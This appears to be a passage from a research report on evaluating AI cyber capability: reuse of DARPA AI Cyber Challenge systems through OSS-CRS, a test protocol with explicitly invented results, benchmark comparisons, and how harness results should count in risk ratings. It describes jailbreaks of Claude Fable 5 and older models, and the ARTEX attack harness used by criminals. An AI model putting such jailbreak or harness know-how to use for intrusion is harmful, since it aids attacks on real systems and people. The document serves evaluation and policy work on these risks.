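DARPA planned to release the finalists' systems, the challenge projects and the competition's infrastructure, and the systems came out first. When Zhang and colleagues published their analysis, they were still waiting for DARPA to release the competition data.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven codebases "largely unusable" outside the original teams more than half a year after the final. The teams had written their systems for an Azure cloud environment that no longer exists. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it requests more machines from Azure while it runs. Only four teams had published a way to run their system on one machine. Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team had standalone versions, and Shellphish had a setup guide.

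Few teams have kept their code up to date. *OSS-CRS*, a May 2026 slide presentation (Chin, 2026), described two of the seven codebases as archived, three as inactive and two as active.

Buttercup is probably the easiest system to start with. It can run on a laptop, and Trail of Bits still maintains it, according to a podcast summary on longform.social. But it used $18,500 of cloud computing in the final, so a laptop run would be weak evidence of what the original could find.

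### OSS-CRS

Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built OSS-CRS to run parts of different systems on one platform. The operator sets each system's processor cores, memory and model budget in a configuration file. Systems call models through a proxy, a program that forwards each request, records its cost and blocks further requests once the budget is spent. Each request specifies a model by a name such as "claude-sonnet", and the operator chooses which model that name refers to. An evaluator can therefore change the model without editing the system's code.

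Moving Atlantis's three bug-finding modules to OSS-CRS took about eight person-days in total. Chin and colleagues then ran them on eight open-source projects and reported ten new bugs. In an August abstract, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report only seven bugs, in six projects. They don't explain the lower count, but maintainers hadn't yet responded to six of the original ten reports.

The ported Atlantis is much smaller than the system that won. It lacks the concolic engines and some backup fuzzers, although concolic execution contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results. The cut in resources matters more. Each project got 384 core-hours (16 cores for 24 hours), while Atlantis planned for up to 36,000 on a full task. The model budget was $50 per project, compared with an average of about $555 in the final.

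The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took over OSS-CRS in April 2026. Its *Meeting Notes* (2026) from that month record that the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems were running on the platform. OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* lists fewer components as verified. These include one Atlantis bug-finding module, a plain fuzzer and several patching agents, but the registry lists Buttercup's patcher only as planned.

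### A test protocol

Both controls described earlier, a plain agent and the system without its model, could run on OSS-CRS. A full test would go as follows.

1. Choose one system and fix its code, prompts, starting inputs, cores, running time and spending limit.
2. Choose bugs that became public after the tested models' training cutoffs, or plant new ones. Cut off internet access during the runs.
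3. Run the system with each model to be compared. Send every request to that model, including requests the system normally sends to other models.
4. Run the system with no model, so that only its fuzzers and other conventional tools work.
5. Run it with a weak model. If the weak model does almost as well as the strong one, the system needs a model but not a very capable one.
6. Give a plain agent the same bugs, fuzz targets, sanitizers, cores and money. Then run it again with a larger budget.
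7. Repeat every run several times.
8. Test each crash against a correct patch for each known bug to remove duplicates. Report the distinct bugs found and the full cost, including failed runs and cloud machines.

The third step changes the system slightly. For example, the three votes FuzzingBrain uses to identify duplicates are less independent if they all come from one model. An evaluator could also run the original mix of models to see whether this matters.

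The table gives invented results for 60 new bugs, two models and five runs of each setup.

| Setup | Average bugs found per run | Found in at least one run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, no model | 20 | 23 | $300 |
| System, weak model | 26 | 32 | $400 |
| System, older model | 36 | 42 | $1,000 |
| System, newer model | 42 | 47 | $1,000 |
| Plain agent, older model | 24 | 33 | $1,000 |
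| Plain agent, newer model | 39 | 46 | $1,000 |
| Plain agent, newer model, triple budget | 44 | 50 | $3,000 |

The system finds 22 more bugs with the newer model than with no model. With the weak model, it finds only 6 more, so the other 16 depend on having a better model.

The system adds 12 bugs to the older model's plain-agent score but only 3 to the newer model's. If the standard deviation between runs is about three bugs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.9. The gain of 12 is therefore clearly real, but the gain of 3 could be chance.

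The newer model beats the older one by 15 bugs when both run in the plain agent, but by only 6 when both run in the system. An evaluator who tested the models only in the system would badly underestimate the improvement, because the system's tools make up for much of the older model's weakness.

If the newer model's published score came from the plain agent at the standard budget, the triple-budget result shows that the score understates the model's capability by at least 5 bugs per run. The system can still improve this estimate. If 3 of its 47 bugs are ones the plain agent never found, even with the larger budget, the two together would have found 53 of the 60, which is a better lower bound than either gives alone.

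### Tests so far

The closest thing to this protocol is CRSBench, a set of 315 C and Java bugs for testing systems on OSS-CRS, drawn partly from the AI Cyber Challenge and partly from Team Atlanta. OpenSSF's *CRSBench* reports a cost of $31,000 for the whole evaluation, so a test of this kind is affordable.

OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* compares a fuzzer with a plain agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 with basic instructions. Both were tested on 304 of the bugs, with three trials per bug of up to eight hours each. The fuzzer found 80 bugs, and the agent found 244, including all but six of the fuzzer's. The agent's model fees averaged $17.07 per trial, or about $15,700 over 921 trials, which is $64 per distinct bug found.

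Five agents also had to find and then fix 51 bugs from DARPA's final.

| Agent and model | Found | Found and fixed | Model cost per finding trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 42 | $10.91 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 43 | 35 | $2.11 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 29 | $1.77 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 28 | $1.26 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 16 | $1.09 |

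The first and last rows use the same agent, so they show the effect of changing only the model. Opus found more than twice as many bugs as Haiku. However, each Opus trial cost ten times as much, so the money spent on three Opus trials per bug would have paid for 30 Haiku trials.

These results partly fill the biggest gap in the competition data, the lack of a plain agent that looked for bugs. The reference fuzzing runs found only 34 of the final's planted bugs, so they missed at least 13 of the 47 that Opus found. Opus's 92% is also higher than the 86% that all seven competition systems found between them. But this set leaves out 12 of the 63 planted bugs, and Opus 4.6 is newer than any model the teams had. The operator of OSS-CRS also chooses the fuzz target, so the agents probably didn't have to search all 301.

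*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) tested different models inside Gondar, an engineered system that finds Java bugs with the same general approach as Atlantis's Java module. Gondar looks for dangerous operations, such as running a system command, and tries to reach them with harmful input. A conventional fuzzer aimed at the known locations of the test bugs triggered 8 of them. Gondar triggered at least 26 with every model tested and 41 with the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the weakest model, Gondar triggered at least 18 more bugs than the fuzzer, and choosing a better model added up to 15 more.

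Sheng and colleagues ran a similar test with FuzzingBrain, restricting it to one model at a time on 36 challenges from the practice rounds. The team later rebuilt the system with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version found 36 of the final's 40 C bugs when given the right fuzz target, compared with 30 for fuzzing alone. The team changed the design and the models together, so the result can't show which of them helped.

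### Patching with newer models

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) allows a fairly direct comparison of patching in 2025 and 2026. Each of ten combinations of coding agent and model tried to patch the 63 crashes from the final, using the agent's default settings and up to three attempts per crash. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand.

The best 2026 combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 bugs, and the weakest fixed about 36. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed 33, even though its total combined three runs and each 2026 combination ran only once. The best agents fixed slightly more than the 43 bugs that the seven competition systems patched between them, but the agents were given every crash instead of having to find it.

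The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5, while moving a model from its maker's own agent to GitHub's Copilot usually changed the result by only a few patches. Even with the best combination of model and agent, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

Two other studies changed the patching system instead. Atlantis's patching system, PatchIsland, repaired 84 of 92 competition bugs (91%) in an internal test, which Kim and colleagues describe as 29.3% better than Buttercup. *Prism* (2026) reports that another multi-agent system fixed 77 of 92. PatchIsland's success rate in the final was 72%, so a system's score on its builders' own test may be a poor guide to how it performs elsewhere.

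### Obstacles to a fair test

A system built for 2025 models can limit a stronger model's performance. Besides its limit of five attempts per model, FuzzingBrain ends each strategy after 30 minutes by default, though a newer model might succeed if it could work for several hours. Evaluators could run the system once with its original limits and once with looser ones, but every change makes it less like the system that competed.

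Some components also depend on a particular kind of model. RoboDuck sorts possible bugs partly by the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, and not every provider reveals these probabilities. A general model may not be able to directly replace the version of Llama that Team Atlanta trained.

OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) from July describe several limits of OSS-CRS. An agent working outside the platform can look for one type of bug across many projects, but OSS-CRS cannot carry knowledge from one project to another, resume an earlier search or choose targets automatically.

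The age of the bugs is a more serious problem, because current models may have memorized the answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using a model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final, but evaluators can't do that with a current model. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a study in which about one in four fixes by AI agents was a memorized patch. That study covered patching, but a model could also have memorized how to trigger a bug. CRSBench gives its data only to approved users, which reduces the risk for future models but doesn't help if a model has already been trained on the bugs from another source.

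New bugs are a better solution. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) gives models a container with a project's source code and a fuzz target, and asks them to cause as many different crashes as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 found a bug in 60 of the 77 challenges, and no model found any in 13 others. Because models can still improve on this benchmark, it is more useful for measuring headroom than one they nearly solve.

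The systems also cover only part of hacking. They need a C or Java project that already has a fuzz target. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) from June propose adding systems that write new fuzz targets, which would allow testing on more code. Even then, a perfect score would be weak evidence of a model's skill at exploitation or intrusion.

### A competition system or a coding agent

For an evaluator who wants to know the most a current model can find, a coding agent with a large budget is the better place to start. It needs little setup, doesn't impose a workflow designed for older models, and improves as its developers update it. The CRSBench results suggest that it also finds most of the bugs without a fuzzer's help. Claude Code alone found 244 of the 304 bugs, and the fuzzer added only six. When the two ran side by side and shared inputs, they found another 12, for a total of 262, though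 some of those 12 may reflect the agent's extra trials.

Giving the agent a fuzzer therefore seems worthwhile, since it is cheap and can find bugs the model misses. A full competition system might find more, particularly with thousands of cores, but apparently nobody has published a comparison between the complete Atlantis running a late-2026 model and a plain agent on the same bugs. Until someone does, there is little reason to expect Atlantis to give a higher estimate of a model's capability than a well-funded coding agent would.

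The competition systems are more useful as a second check. If one of them finds bugs that a coding agent missed after many attempts, the coding agent's score underestimated what the model can help find. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model has reached its limit, because the old system may be holding the model back.

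## Whether an engineered system's results should count in a model's risk rating

AI developers use test results to decide how much protection a model needs before release. If an engineered system gets much better results from a model than the developer's tests did, the developer may have chosen safeguards that are too weak. But those results may come mostly from the system's fuzzers, or depend on a setup that few attackers could run.

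### How developers rate cyber risk

The developer first sets a threshold, a level of capability at which a model could enable serious harm without extra safeguards. The threshold depends on a *threat model*, which describes who might misuse the model, what they already have and what they would try to do. The developer then tests the model and judges whether it has reached the threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that setting and testing these thresholds can both be difficult for cyber risks.

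In 2025, a model met OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real attacks. Both descriptions leave a lot to judgment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report that this problem is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored 12 companies' frameworks, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

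The frameworks in force when GPT-5 came out covered harnesses. OpenAI aimed to test with the best harnesses available and to approximate the high end of the capability attackers could draw out of a model. Anthropic committed to considering what a realistic attacker could gain from harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind sought to test its models with harnesses like those people would probably build around them. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to draw out a model's capabilities as well as the attackers in each risk scenario could.

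These commitments favor counting an engineered system's results if an attacker in the threat model could run the system. If *A* is the set of harnesses and budgets available to those attackers, the rating should depend on the highest *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*) for any harness and budget in *A*. Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in *A*.

### What attackers run

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes an open-source harness that attackers have used since at least August 2026. The user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language, and specialized agents carry out the attack. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. Attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and did not appear to refuse work presented as penetration testing.

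In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers in one campaign took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says attackers with minimal expertise can use ARTEX for complex attacks on several targets at once. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states use it.

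Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar account in November, reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking harnesses "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." It named ARTEX and five others, including PentAGI and RedAmon. These harnesses work faster and search more thoroughly than a person, but they exploit familiar weaknesses with tools that attackers already had. They are also noisy, and good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen.

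So a threat model that assumes attackers have only a chat window is out of date. But the systems attackers are known to run are much closer to a packaged penetration-testing tool than to Atlantis, which used thousands of processor cores. These accounts cover only attacks that somebody noticed, so they may miss harder-to-detect systems run by more capable groups.

### Reasons to count the results

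Capable attackers can build or buy engineered systems. Each finalist in DARPA's competition received $2 million, a small sum for an intelligence agency. Riegler and colleagues argue that policy on offensive AI is mainly aimed at states and organized criminals, who have the expertise to build a harness. But these groups already have skilled hackers, so a model may add less to what they can do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that, for dangerous capabilities in general, the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, an expert, an organization and a state. A state may benefit mainly from being able to attack many more targets with the same staff.

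Published harnesses also spread. ARTEX's developer, who said the tool was for authorized testing, withdrew the code on October 8 after reports of abuse. By then, others had copied and modified it, and a commercial version was available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

Most of the published systems from DARPA's final still need a lot of work before outsiders can run them. But Atlantis's bug-finding modules have been moved to OSS-CRS, which suggests that a determined group could get parts of these systems running.

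Another reason is that a release can be hard to undo. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or add safeguards, so a harness built a year later will work with it too. This argument is weaker for models that run on the developer's servers. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours. But withdrawing a model disrupts every customer, and attackers keep any vulnerabilities they already found with it.

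### Reasons not to count them

Conventional tools may produce most of an engineered system's results, as they did in the pipeline built around a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Counting that pipeline's full score in the model's risk rating would make a model that runs on a laptop look dangerous.

Evaluators can deal with this by subtracting the score of the same system without the model, or with a model that attackers can already get. The second comparison suits a release decision better because it measures what the release would add. But it can make the engineered system's results look less alarming than those of a simple test. In the previous section's invented results, the newer model found more bugs with the engineered system than with the plain agent, but its lead over the older model was much smaller. Counting the system's results would therefore raise the rating if the threshold is a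 fixed level of capability, and lower it if the threshold is a gain over existing models.

Most attackers also lack the means to run something like Atlantis, but they may not need it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every capture-the-flag challenge in a study for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people helped only when a process got stuck. Low skill is therefore a poor reason to leave plain agents and packaged harnesses out of a threat model, though it is a better reason to leave out systems that need thousands of cores and a team of engineers.

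The hardest objection to answer is that a developer could rate a model correctly and then see the rating change because a stranger published a better harness. The change could be large. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen, a consulting firm, ranked 18 models on attacking a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, 67 points behind Mythos. When Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, it rivaled Mythos.

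If a new harness lets attackers do more with a model, the risk has increased. Stelling and colleagues point out that better harnesses can require new safeguards even when the model stays the same. Software companies already have to fix flaws that outsiders discover after release. A developer would still need to know in advance which outside results count. Otherwise, a security vendor's marketing could change the rating of the developer's model.

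### The June 2026 export-control dispute

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both down for everyone.

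The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials about the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

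Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that three less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also write such code.

The administration and Anthropic were using different measures. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass "the bar that Mythos set." If the concern is the model's full ability, any way past the safeguards could be serious, because it might also work for more dangerous requests. Anthropic measured how much the answers in the report added to what people could get elsewhere, and apparently they added nothing.

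Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about those vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show what the same technique could have produced on harder code. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the answer. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask.

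Riegler and colleagues argue that the report measured a combination of model, prompt and task, while the government restricted the model alone. To test how well counting jailbreaks predicts harm, they also ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models and had another model judge which succeeded.

| Model | Attacks judged successful | Attacks that produced usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|
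| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |

The last column comes from one person's reading of the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. But three automated graders also found a large gap between the models. A rule that rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have treated the two alike.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Their assessment helped settle whether the safeguards worked, but it didn't establish a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

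### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
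- how easily attackers can find the technique.

According to Riegler and colleagues, the first score is zero when a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. The whole rating is then zero. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

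Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of Java software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been rated severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The "equivalent harness" condition helps separate the model from the system. In effect, assessors measure

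*S*(jailbroken model, *h*, *b*) − *S*(public model, *h*, *b*),

so any bugs that the harness's fuzzers find on their own appear in both terms and cancel out. Without this condition, the Booz Allen result could be misleading. Sonnet 5 with a harness rivaled Mythos's benchmark score, but Mythos might have pulled ahead again with the same harness.

The scale rates jailbreaks, but applying the same rule to models would lower a new model's rating as public models improved, even though attackers could do more than before. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. A relative score helps developers decide whether one more release adds risk, but they also need a fixed threshold to decide when a capability is dangerous in itself.

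### Who should assess the system

Riegler and colleagues propose that whoever builds the harness should assess what the complete system can do. The model's developer can't test every harness that others will build. The harness builder controls the prompts, tools and coordination, and can best foresee their effects.

European law already has similar rules in other areas. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must take care over the components it uses and is responsible for the security of the finished product. But the AI Act's categories don't clearly cover harness builders. Under 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute. Other duties begin when someone puts a system on the market or into service, which may never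 happen with a harness used only for internal tests.

Riegler and colleagues would apply the duty to people who report or rely on capability figures, not to attackers, who would ignore it. The model's developer would still have to publish its results as a lower bound and describe the test conditions. It would also have to do more testing before releasing a downloadable model.

The proposal would work well for a company like XBOW, which can swap models in its own system and could run the controls missing from its GPT-5 results. But security vendors benefit from impressive scores, so outsiders would need to check their assessments. The proposal would have helped much less with ARTEX, because its developer could have assessed the first version but not the modified copies that others now run with models of their choice.

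### Four rating rules applied to GPT-5

OpenAI rated GPT-5 below its "High" threshold in August 2025, about a week before XBOW published its results. Four possible rules would have handled this case differently.

| Rule | When the answer arrives | Likely effect on GPT-5's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Before release | Probably none |
| Required engineered-system test | Before release | Possibly raised to "High" |
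| Re-rating after outside results | Weeks after release | More tests, then possibly raised to "High" |
| Separate ratings for model and system | Before release for the model, later for each system | None for GPT-5, possibly "High" for XBOW's system |

A *safety margin* means acting before a model's score reaches the threshold, to allow for better harnesses. On XBOW's public benchmark, engineered systems beat a good coding agent by 5 to 10 points and a second attempt added about 11, so a margin of 20 points might cover both. But a margin is hard to apply when a model never succeeds. GPT-5 failed all 30 unaided trials in each of OpenAI's five network scenarios, but its true success rate in each could still be as high as about 10%. GPT-5 also matched o3 in OpenAI's main capture-the-flag results, so a margin on those scores would have given both models the same rating.

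If OpenAI had been required to test GPT-5 in an engineered system, it would probably have seen the model's advantage before release. XBOW's system finds and exploits flaws in live websites without human help, which arguably meets the second part of OpenAI's threshold. But XBOW had already topped HackerOne's leaderboard using older models, so by the same reasoning some of those models might have deserved a "High" rating too, unless OpenAI counted only GPT-5's gain over them. Choosing a system would also have been difficult, because XBOW's was private and the finalists in DARPA's competition were only just releasing theirs.

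*Re-rating* would have started with XBOW's report. OpenAI could then have run GPT-5 and o3 in both a plain agent and XBOW's system, which would have shown how much of the result came from the model. A re-rating rule needs a clear trigger, such as a repeatable result from a named model version that beats the developer's own result by a set amount. XBOW's report might not have met that trigger, because XBOW and OpenAI used different tasks and baselines.

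With *separate ratings*, OpenAI would have rated GPT-5 in a good coding agent with a large budget, and XBOW would have rated its own product. XBOW limits its agents to targets it has permission to attack, so its product could be highly capable and still pose little risk. This rule is the most informative, but every new pairing of model and harness could need another rating, and there might be nobody who takes responsibility for a tool like ARTEX.

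For a hosted model like GPT-5, combining a safety margin with re-rating seems most practical, because the developer can still tighten safeguards after release. A downloadable model needs the engineered-system test before release, because its developer can't reliably tighten safeguards afterward. Packaged harnesses of the kind attackers already use would suit that test better than Atlantis. The developer should also run the same harnesses with the best model already available for download, to see how much capability the new one would add.
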